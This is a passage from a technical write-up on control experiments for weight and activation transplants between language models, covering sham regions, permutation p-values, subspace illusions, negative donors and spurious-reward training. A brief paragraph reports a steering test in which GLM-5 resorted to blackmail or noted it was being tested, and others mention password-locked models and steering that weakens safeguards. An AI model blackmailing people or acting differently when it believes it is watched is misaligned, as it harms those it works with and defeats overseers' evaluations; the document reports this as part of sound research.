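minimize over γ: loss(γ ⊙ θ_D + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_R), with at most s ones in γ.

Gradient descent can't work directly on zeros and ones. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore gave every parameter an adjustable score S and computed

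γ = γ₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀) ⊙ σ(S),

where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The starting mask γ₀ selects the 0.001% of parameters that fine-tuning moved furthest. The scores start out so low that γ equals γ₀, and a rising score then adds a parameter to the region or drops one from it. They ran 100 steps of this search on the task's training examples and kept at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500.

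The grafted models kept at least 95% of the donors' accuracy. The table gives scores on four tasks. It includes two types of region that did not come from the search, each 0.01% of the model. For the sensitivity-based regions, Panigrahi and colleagues chose the parameters with the largest Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly a parameter affects the pre-trained model's output on the task.

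| Task | Donor | Region from the search | Most sensitive parameters | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| News topic (AG News) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| Are these questions paraphrases? (QQP) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The scores are percentages correct, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that penalizes both missed paraphrases and false alarms. With the random region as the baseline, the learned region recovers between 88% and 101% of the gap. Parameter count can't explain this, because random regions a hundred times larger scored 78.7, 67.8, 50.7 and 51.8, hardly better than the small ones. Choosing the parameters that changed most isn't enough either, since those regions did much worse than learned regions of the same small size.

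The sentiment results are a reason not to treat the learned region as the place where the skill resides, because two almost separate sets of donor weights worked nearly equally well. The most sensitive parameters reached 90.8%, although only about 9% of the parameters in either region were also in the other. The random region's 77.8% also suggests that the recipient could already do much of this task, whereas on QNLI it was at chance.

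Sparse localization also depended on how the donor was trained. The donors above were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues instead fine-tuned with AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates by its recent gradients, they found no sparse region that performed well on the sentiment task or QNLI. They found such regions again when they added a small penalty on the total distance the parameters moved, and also when they trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once without the penalty. A failed sparse transplant from an AdamW donor is poor evidence that the donor's weights lack the skill, because the skill may be spread over many more parameters.

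### How much a search can find by itself

The random regions in the table had a disadvantage besides their location, which is that no search had selected them for their scores. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let g be the list of gradients, so that g_i tells how fast the loss rises as parameter i increases. For small changes,

loss(θ_R + γ ⊙ Δ) ≈ loss(θ_R) + Σ γ_i g_i Δ_i.

The search lowers the loss by choosing parameters for which g_i Δ_i is strongly negative. If we replace Δ with a shuffled copy, the products are still negative for about half the parameters by chance. Because choosing which changes to keep is a form of training, the search can select from those parameters and lower the loss even though the shuffled changes contain none of the donor's skill.

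Training a mask can make a network accurate even when its weights are random. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues took small image classifiers with random weights and trained only a mask, which kept some weights unchanged and set the rest to zero. A network for handwritten digits stayed at chance, about 10%, with random masks, but reached 95.3% on test images with learned masks, against 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a larger network reached 65.4%, against 75.4%. When the researchers also rescaled the surviving weights and reduced each one to a constant with its original sign, their deepest network reached 76.5%, against 78.3% for ordinary training of its weights.

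Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied this to ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark. Their search gives each weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each layer and adjusts only the scores. In a random network of 69 million weights, it found a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of images correctly. This matched a smaller network trained in the usual way but fell short of the 78.1% that the large network reached with trained weights. Performance was best when the search kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible subnetworks is largest. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also helped, because it increased the number of possible subnetworks.

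The distribution of the random weights also mattered. The same search reached only 68.0% when the weights were normally distributed instead of constants with random signs. A sham donor's changes should therefore be the same sizes as the real donor's, or the difference in sizes could itself make the search more or less successful.

These masks either keep a random weight or set it to zero, while a graft gives each parameter one of two values. *Slot Machines* (2021) is closer to grafting because its search picks one of several fixed random values for each connection. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applies the score-based search to the architecture behind language models.

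A sparse graft gives the search much less freedom. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million parameters to use takes about 125,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes, while specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to use takes about 60 million bits. A search over meaningless changes would therefore probably not build an image classifier within a sparse graft. But 16 kilobytes is four times what the 2,048-number vector in the previous section could hold, and the recipient is a capable pre-trained model, in which the search may only need to find a trigger.

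### Shams that go through the same search

When experimenters use optimization to find the region to transplant, they need to find the sham regions the same way. They build a sham donor by shuffling Δ within each weight matrix, then run the whole search on it with the same training examples, starting rule, number of steps, learning rate and size limit. They transplant the best region from the sham donor into the recipient and score it on the same new questions as the real one. Repeating this with fresh shuffles gives a range of scores that the search can reach without the donor's skill.

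These shams are still needed when the transplant is tested on new questions. Such testing guards against choosing a region that works only on the search examples, but a search can also find a solution that works on new inputs, as the masks over random weights did.

None of the comparison regions in the table came from a search over scrambled changes. The results therefore show that the learned regions beat unsearched ones, but not how much the search contributed. Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the learned region to its pre-trained values and trained only those parameters. QNLI accuracy was 87.4%, higher than the 84.7% with the donor's values. So the region is a good place to put the skill, but values other than the donor's also work there.

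If an experimenter tries ten blocks of layers, even by hand, and reports the best, each sham should also be the best of ten. If a single sham has a 5% chance of matching the reported score, the best of ten independent shams has a 40% chance.

### The permutation p-value

Once there are several shams, the experimenter can ask how often a sham does as well as the real transplant. Suppose there are N shams and b of them score at least as high. If the real transplant were just another sham, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The probability of a place as high as the one it took, or higher, would be at most

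p = (1 + b) / (1 + N).

The 1 in the numerator counts the real transplant itself, so p can never be zero.

| Shams | At least as good as the real transplant | p |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 19 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 199 | 0 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
| 199 | 4 | 5/200 = 0.025 |

With 19 shams, one successful sham raises p above the usual threshold of 0.05. A search as short as the 100 steps of Panigrahi and colleagues makes 199 shams practical. Sometimes the design limits the number of shams. A block of 7 layers fits into a 32-layer model in only 26 positions, so moving the block gives at most 25 shams and a p of at least 0.038. Neighbouring positions also share most of their layers, so even that p is too low.

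The formula holds only if every sham goes through the same steps as the real transplant and has its own random draw. Running one sham with five sampling seeds gives a better estimate of its score, but it still counts as one sham in N. Using more test questions doesn't raise N either.

Shan used 32 random directions for each measurement but computed a different p-value. The experiment took the difference between a model's activations when naming the next item in a sequence, such as the numbers 0 to 15, and when naming the previous one. It then added this difference to the model's activations while the model worked on another sequence, such as the letters a to p. Shan subtracted the average effect of the random directions and tested whether what remained was consistent across the 16 starting items, by flipping the signs of the items' effects in every possible combination. One of 36 candidate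 transfers passed all the checks, with p = 0.007 after correction for the number of candidates. Because this test measures consistency across inputs, while the ranking formula measures whether the real transplant stands out among the shams, a transplant can pass one and fail the other.

### What a working or failing sham implies

If the shams work as well as the real transplant, the gain does not require the donor's content. Either the disturbance released something the recipient could already do, or it raised the score for some other reason. Dahiya and Blondin found this when they overwrote activations with random numbers and got almost the full effect. If only the search-matched shams work, the search has either found a trigger or trained the skill into the recipient from the task examples. Neither result shows that the donor's part lacks the skill, because a donor layer could compute products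 and also happen to stop the recipient from guessing.

Shams can also produce part of the gain. If the damage-matched shams in the multiplication example average 40%, disturbance accounts for half of the 60-point gain. Using the shams as the baseline lowers the recovery fraction from 0.75 to (70 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.60.

If every sham fails, generic disturbance of the kinds the shams matched can't explain the gain, but a specific trigger still can. Suppose the recipient would start multiplying if its weights moved a certain distance in one particular direction. With a million weights, a random change of that length typically moves them only about a thousandth as far in that direction, so 199 random shams would all fail to trigger the behaviour and p would be 0.005. Similarly, thousands of random phrases would fail to unlock a password-locked model, even though the password contains no answers.

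## Random-subspace and random-direction transplants

An activation is a list of d numbers, and a behaviour may depend on only a few directions in that d-dimensional space. To test this, an experimenter can transplant the donor's values along those directions and leave the rest of the recipient's activation unchanged. The matching control does the same along random directions. If the control works equally well, the choice of directions didn't matter.

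Let δ = h_D − h_R be the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations on the same input. The k chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, form the columns of a matrix P. The transplant changes the recipient's activation to

h_R + PPᵀδ.

Pᵀδ gives the difference between donor and recipient along each of the k chosen directions, and P converts those k numbers back into a change in activation. For the sham, the experimenter draws k vectors of d independent normal random numbers, makes them orthogonal by QR decomposition, and uses the result, Q, in place of P. Each new Q counts as one sham in the permutation p-value.

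### How little a random subspace delivers

This plain version of the control is weak because it transplants only a small part of δ when k is much smaller than d. If Q had all d columns, the squared lengths of δ's components along them would add up to the squared length of δ. Because Q is oriented at random, each column accounts for 1/d of that total on average, and k columns account for k/d. With k = 16 and d = 4,096, the random transplant delivers an average of 16/4,096 = 0.4% of the squared length, or about 6% of the length.

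Suppose the chosen subspace captures 60% of the squared length, which is 77% of the length. The real transplant is then about 12 times as large as the sham, so the sham may fail only because it barely changes the recipient. Drawing more random subspaces doesn't help, since nearly all of them capture between 4% and 8% of the length.

One fix is to rescale the sham, multiplying QQᵀδ by |PPᵀδ| / |QQᵀδ|. This tests whether any change of the same length in the same place would produce the behaviour. For a single added direction, the experimenter draws one random vector and gives it the length of the real one. But in the example, the rescaled sham pushes the recipient 12 times as far along the random directions as the donor differs from it, and activations may hardly vary along most of those directions in normal use.

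The other repair is to draw the directions from the model's own activation covariance, the record of how its activations vary together. The experimenter collects m activations a₁, …, a_m on ordinary text, subtracts their mean ā, and computes

g = (1/√m) Σ zᵢ(aᵢ − ā),

where the zᵢ are independent normal random numbers. The vector g varies from draw to draw in the way the activations themselves vary. Repeating this k times and making the results orthogonal gives a subspace, which still needs rescaling. It tests whether any directions that the model commonly uses would work. Replacing the aᵢ with donor-recipient differences on unrelated prompts tests whether any typical difference between the two models would work.

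These sham transplants can also serve as the baseline. For example, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports the effect of a learned subspace only as how much it exceeds the effect of the controls.

### Random directions that resemble the real one

Directions drawn from the model's activations may partly coincide with the direction under test. In the preprint *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this overlap for a vector meant to stop the model Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users regardless of the truth. They built the vector by averaging the activation differences within 128 pairs of contrasting examples, and compared it with 320 random vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind was uniformly random, and the second mixed the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the third, they reversed about half of the 128 differences, chosen at random,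 before averaging.

Every vector was scaled to cause the same average shift in next-word probabilities on neutral prompts, just as a sham transplant can be matched for damage. For a direction v of length 1 and a small strength c, the shift is about ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Matching the vectors' lengths fixes c, but vᵀFv still depends on direction, so vectors of equal length can cause different shifts.

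The real vector moved the model's preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 on a log-odds scale. The table gives the effect that 5% of the random vectors exceeded. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A larger standard deviation of the cosine means more of the random vectors lie close to the real one or its opposite.

| Random vectors | Effect exceeded by 5% | Number that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Corrected p |
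|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Mixes of the top eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 0.009 |
| Differences randomly reversed | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the real vector failed against the randomly reversed differences. But the four vectors that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They contained much of the content under test, so their success is poor evidence that the content is unnecessary. The mixes of eight directions have a similar limitation. If the real vector lay entirely within that eight-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of the mixes' cosines with it would be 1/√8 = 0.354, and the measured value of 0.338 is close to this. The comparison therefore shows that most other mixes of those eight directions work less well, but not whether the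 eight directions matter. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the p-value.

### How often arbitrary directions change behaviour

Informal experiments from 2024 suggested that random directions do very little. Random vectors of the same length as effective trained ones mostly made a model rephrase its usual answer, if they changed anything. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also found almost no effect. A random direction changed the judged behaviour score by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the strength chosen for the real vectors, but this check covered only six combinations with one random seed.

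Research from 2025 found that steering a model in random directions can weaken its safeguards. In *SteerCheck*, one in 20 uniformly random vectors had more than half the real vector's effect. This doesn't contradict the 2024 observation, because Luo and colleagues matched the random and real vectors for disturbance, whereas the earlier experiments matched them for length.

Vectors with an unrelated meaning can have larger effects than random ones. The Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to suppress the open-weight model GLM-5's awareness of being tested by steering it in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article and so a weak source for details, reports that a control vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed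 to suppress this awareness. The control came from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while the model steered towards the top shelf remarked that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give exact figures for a similar comparison. They studied function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task from worked examples. They shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, then tested whether adding the function vector restored the task. For reference, they copied the last token's activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means the vector raised the right answer's margin over the alternative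 as much as this copying did.

| Added vector, all of equal length | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Three non-random comparison vectors | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09, including the random vector |
| Random vector | 0.18 | See above |

One of the comparison vectors was the function vector of another task, and in Qwen it worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. The other two came from the difference between unshuffled and shuffled prompts, so they may have contained relevant content. A test against the random vector alone would have suggested that Qwen needed the past-tense vector specifically. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering had a strong effect there, and they used 64 prompts for each, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

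An experimenter who transplants a direction should also transplant several vectors with unrelated meanings, built from the same donor by the same procedure and scaled to disturb the recipient network equally.

### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can beat every random one and still work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has three hidden units. On an input x they take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

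2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3) = x.

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 is causally disconnected, meaning it changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

Units 1 and 2 form a two-dimensional space that plays no part in the normal computation. The recipient and donor are two runs of the same network, with inputs 1 and 5. In these two dimensions, the recipient's activation is (1, 0) and the donor's is (5, 0), so the difference is δ = (4, 0). The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2) mixes the two units equally. Since v · δ = 4/√2, the patch along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2).

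| Patch | Units 1 and 2 afterwards | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 alone | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both units in full | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Along v | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |

The last patch reproduces the donor's output exactly. The donor and recipient differ in the disconnected unit, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit's activity.

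Random directions can't expose this, just as random weight changes miss a specific trigger. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even a rescaled random direction would typically move this output only about 1/45 as far as v does. The table suggests two better tests. One is to patch the whole activation, which has no effect on the output here. The other is to remove the disconnected part of v and patch along what remains, which is only unit 2 and also has no effect.

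Makelov and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-2 Small on the task with repeated names. They copied activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order to make the model prefer the wrong name. They found the direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the output as intended. They searched the 3,072 neurons of a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to this task. The layer's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons are disconnected. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer.

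The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later part of the model, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as disconnected if three attention heads that copy names don't use it to compute where to attend. The residual-stream direction passes both tests, while the feed-forward direction fails both. They also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the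 layer has learned.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that real representations usually have a disconnected part too, because activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore. A test that penalizes disconnected parts will therefore reject genuine directions.

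Wu and colleagues illustrate this with unit 3 of the small network, which carries the signal. If all three units count as one layer, the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs of 1 and 5, they patch along the connected part and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would count as an illusion.

That figure depends on leaving the connected part at length 0.45. Subspace patching requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. But v then also passes, because its connected part points in the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one when the layer includes all three units. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion, though not their arithmetic. The test does work when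 the layer contains only units 1 and 2.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the boundaries between a network's components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating their example would exchange the genuine and illusory directions. They argue that the boundaries matter in real transformers because attention heads and feed-forward layers do different jobs. A feed-forward layer could also contain two useful signals that cancel, but they consider this unlikely because their argument implies that nearly every such layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

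The two groups also disagree about the measurements. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's predictions, which Wu and colleagues treat as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally share a signal, and that three with this effect would be enough to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one answer.

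### Where the dispute stands

More recent papers treat the illusion as one case of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a model's usual activations into harmless ones and pernicious ones, which can activate hidden pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes the illusion as a special case of features that work through spurious pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Researchers then know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them.

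Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a preprint, offer a test that doesn't require agreement on what counts as an illusion. They compare a learned subspace with the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up:

effect of the subspace + effect of the rest = effect of the whole.

Patching a subspace can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole component only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, patching along v adds 4 to the output, patching along the orthogonal direction subtracts 4, and patching both units leaves the output unchanged. By the same approximation, patching the rest of GPT-2's feed-forward layer has an effect of −8% − 46.7%, or about −55%.

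Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually rewards a larger effect without limit, so it favours subspaces that exclude directions opposing the effect. They changed the objective to match the effect of switching the whole input and tested it across fourteen models. At the last state before the output, the learned effect fell from far above that target to close to it. Inside the network, the usual objective also produced effects where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

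Anyone who transplants a learned subspace should therefore also transplant the donor's whole activation at the same place. If the subspace recovers 60% of the gap and the whole activation recovers 20%, the extra 40 points are not evidence that the subspace carries the behaviour. Training the subspace to match the donor's output, rather than to push the output as far as possible, should reduce the excess.

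### Changing the content of a subspace

None of these comparisons shows whether the recipient computes with the transplanted content. Shih and colleagues tested this directly, within one model, on a task with a known rule. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal record of this bit, in a 16-dimensional subspace at the token that states it, without changing the visible text.

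If the subspace carries the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. On items where the edited and original states lead to different answers, it did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of equal rank in random subspaces gave about 2%, as did edits orthogonal to the chosen subspace. The random comparison is weak evidence if it matches only rank, because a random 16-dimensional subspace of the model's 3,584 dimensions captures only about 7% of the full edit's length.

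Two further controls are more informative. In the first, Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, and the model's answer changed with it. The model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other. In the second, they inserted an activation from another sequence, in which the same state had led to a different answer. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move on 80% of items and gave the other sequence's answer on 20%. The edit therefore carries the state, and the recipient supplies the rule for updating it, since a component that only pushed the model towards one answer would not produce this pattern.

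A function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples in the first version of the task. Only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, more than the 0.4% expected by chance but far too little to count as the same edit. In the two language tasks, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and unshuffled prompts. Scaled down to that length, they scored 0.007 and 0.017. Copying the activation from the unshuffled prompt at that one layer also did almost nothing, so the steering vectors did not work by recreating it. The task information may still be at other tokens or spread over several layers, which a patch at one token and one layer would miss.

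## Donors that lack the behaviour

A negative donor is a network that lacks the behaviour but otherwise resembles the real donor. The experimenter copies the same part of it into the same place in the recipient, then scores the recipient on the same questions. Random shams can't replace this control, because training gives weights a structure that shuffling destroys. A layer from almost any trained network might improve the recipient by making its answers longer or tidier, while a shuffled layer would only add noise.

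In the multiplication example, the real donor's layer raised the recipient's score from 10% to 70%. If a layer from a network fine-tuned on recipes raises it to 65%, a donor that can't multiply provides nearly all of the gain, and the real donor's layer may be only a trigger. If the recipe layer leaves the score at 10%, the gain depends on something the recipe donor lacks, which could be the ability to multiply or a trigger that the real donor acquired while learning to multiply.

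### Five negative donors, from least to most similar

| Negative donor | What it shares with the real donor | Explanation excluded if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture and the spread of the starting weights | Any layer of this shape would help |
| Shared base checkpoint | All training before fine-tuning | Undoing the recipient's own fine-tuning would help |
| Model fine-tuned equally long on unrelated data | The base model, optimizer and number of steps | Any fine-tuning would help |
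| Model fine-tuned on the same inputs with shuffled labels | Also the inputs, the answer format and the frequency of each answer | Familiarity with the questions and the format would help |
| Checkpoint from just before the behaviour appeared | Everything except the last stretch of training | Something the donor learned earlier would help |

Outperforming an untrained network is a very weak test of a real donor. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) connected the first layers of an untrained network to the last layers of a trained one and found low functional similarity wherever it joined them, because random layers provide no useful representation.

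The base checkpoint is useful as a negative donor when the recipient is another fine-tuned version of the same base. If the recipient is the base itself, copying the weights changes nothing. Suppose the original donor is tuned for mathematics and the recipient for chat. Copying a base layer into the chat model removes chat training's changes to that layer. If the chat model then multiplies correctly, chat training had been suppressing the skill, and the mathematics donor may have helped only by removing that suppression.

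If a donor was trained on unrelated data, the experimenter should check that its training changed the weights in the tested component about as much as the real donor's training did, for the same reason that shams need to match in size.

A donor trained on shuffled labels can learn what answers look like but not how they depend on the questions. If the training text includes worked solutions, the experimenter must shuffle these along with the final answers, or the donor can still learn the method. Training on wrong answers may also teach a model to stop using an ability it already had. A layer from such a donor could suppress the recipient's own ability to multiply, which would make the real donor look better by comparison. A recipe donor should not have this effect, so if the recipient can multiply with the recipe donor's layer but not with the shuffled-label donor's, suppression is a likely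 reason.

The checkpoint from just before the behaviour appeared gives the closest comparison, but it is available only if the donor's developers saved its weights often. It is also the checkpoint most likely to contain most of the skill already.

If a search chose the part to transplant, each negative donor needs the same search, as with the search-matched shams. With only one negative donor, the permutation formula gives a p-value of at least 1/2, so it is worth training several from different random seeds when training takes little compute.

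### Checking that the behaviour is absent

A low score doesn't establish that a negative donor lacks the behaviour. In the preprint *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Two of them each scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they would have looked equally good as negative donors. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

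The experimenter should therefore put a negative donor through the same tests of latent capacity as the recipient: better prompts, many attempts, a few training examples and a trained constant vector. Mao and colleagues add another test, in which a coin toss determines whether each answer earns a reward during training. These rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so if accuracy still rises, the skill must have come from somewhere else, most likely the model's earlier training.

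Each checkpoint was trained for 500 steps. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, the model gained an average of 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. At the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, it started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. Five billion tokens into the next stage, which used more selective data, it started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

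The checkpoint that started at 2.5% appears to come from just before the behaviour emerged, which makes it similar to the real donor. But it probably already had many of the parts the behaviour needs, because every run with correct rewards raised it to between 61.5% and 90.5%. The checkpoint at 34 billion tokens is much more likely to lack the skill, but it also lacks much else that the real donor has. An experimenter who can run two negative donors should therefore use one early checkpoint and one close to the real donor. The right checkpoints also depend on the task. After 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards took the same model to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

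Random-reward training can easily fail to reveal a latent skill. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Results also varied widely between runs from the same checkpoint. The experimenter should report the mean across runs, because choosing the best run by accuracy uses the correct answers that the method was meant to exclude.

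### Training that brings out a skill without teaching it

The result that made random rewards a research topic also complicates making negative donors. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In an earlier version of the abstract, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the answer format. Spurious rewards that worked for Qwen models often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

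Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. A rule called clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its upper limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 never reaches its limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, tend to write solutions as program code without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

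Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that the Qwen models had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A related preprint, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

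In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the effect of clipping is at most about one-seventeenth the size of the ordinary training signal. This isn't decisive, because a small consistent bias can accumulate while the ordinary signal averages out under random rewards. Their experiments are better evidence, since the model often still improved under random rewards without clipping. A Llama model trained on another model's reasoning went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable around step 150. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorization, because they report that this model's base and teacher had also seen MATH-500 material.

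Oertell, Zhan and colleagues blame the choice of algorithm more broadly. In their experiments with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but could rise or fall considerably under GRPO and the related PPO. On a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO tended to make the options that were already more likely even more so. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baseline, arguing that a gain in reasoning should at least exceed what worked examples in the prompt achieve without training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues similarly find that the chat template lowers the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and that much of the apparent gain disappears when the untrained model answers without it.

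The results of Mao and colleagues don't fit neatly with any of these accounts. Their arithmetic problems were synthetic, so the OLMo 2 checkpoints can't simply have memorized them. They also trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the answers didn't differ in quality. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

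Whatever the cause, training on random rewards, wrong answers or even meaningless questions can improve a model's performance on the task. A model trained in one of these ways counts as a negative donor only if testing shows that it still lacks the behaviour, and the result may differ between Qwen and Llama.

A donor trained on random rewards can still be a useful control if it has acquired the behaviour. Suppose the same layer is copied into the base model from this donor and, separately, from a donor trained on correct rewards. If both copies produce the behaviour equally well, the base model needs nothing that only correct rewards could teach, and the layer very likely triggers the behaviour rather than carrying it. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward baselines as a diagnostic control for reinforcement learning in general.

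### How an adapter can learn the task

When donor and recipient come from separate training runs, the same information lies along different directions in their activations, so an experimenter may insert an adapter between the two networks. The simplest adapter computes Wa + b from the donor's activation a, where W is a trained matrix and b a trained list of constants. Model stitching uses such an adapter to connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Both networks stay frozen while the adapter trains, usually on the correct labels for the task. A high score is supposed to show that the two networks represent similar information.

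The adapter can learn the task itself, which complicates this control. Suppose the donor sorts its inputs into ten well-separated clusters of activations, and the recipient's last layers give the right class whenever they receive an activation typical of that class. The adapter then only has to map each cluster to activations typical of the correct class. A map of the form Wa + b can send any ten points to any ten others, as long as the first ten span at least nine dimensions. There are 10! ways to match ten clusters to ten classes, so specifying the correct match takes about 22 bits. An adapter between two layers of 512 units has 262,656 parameters, far more than it needs to store that match.

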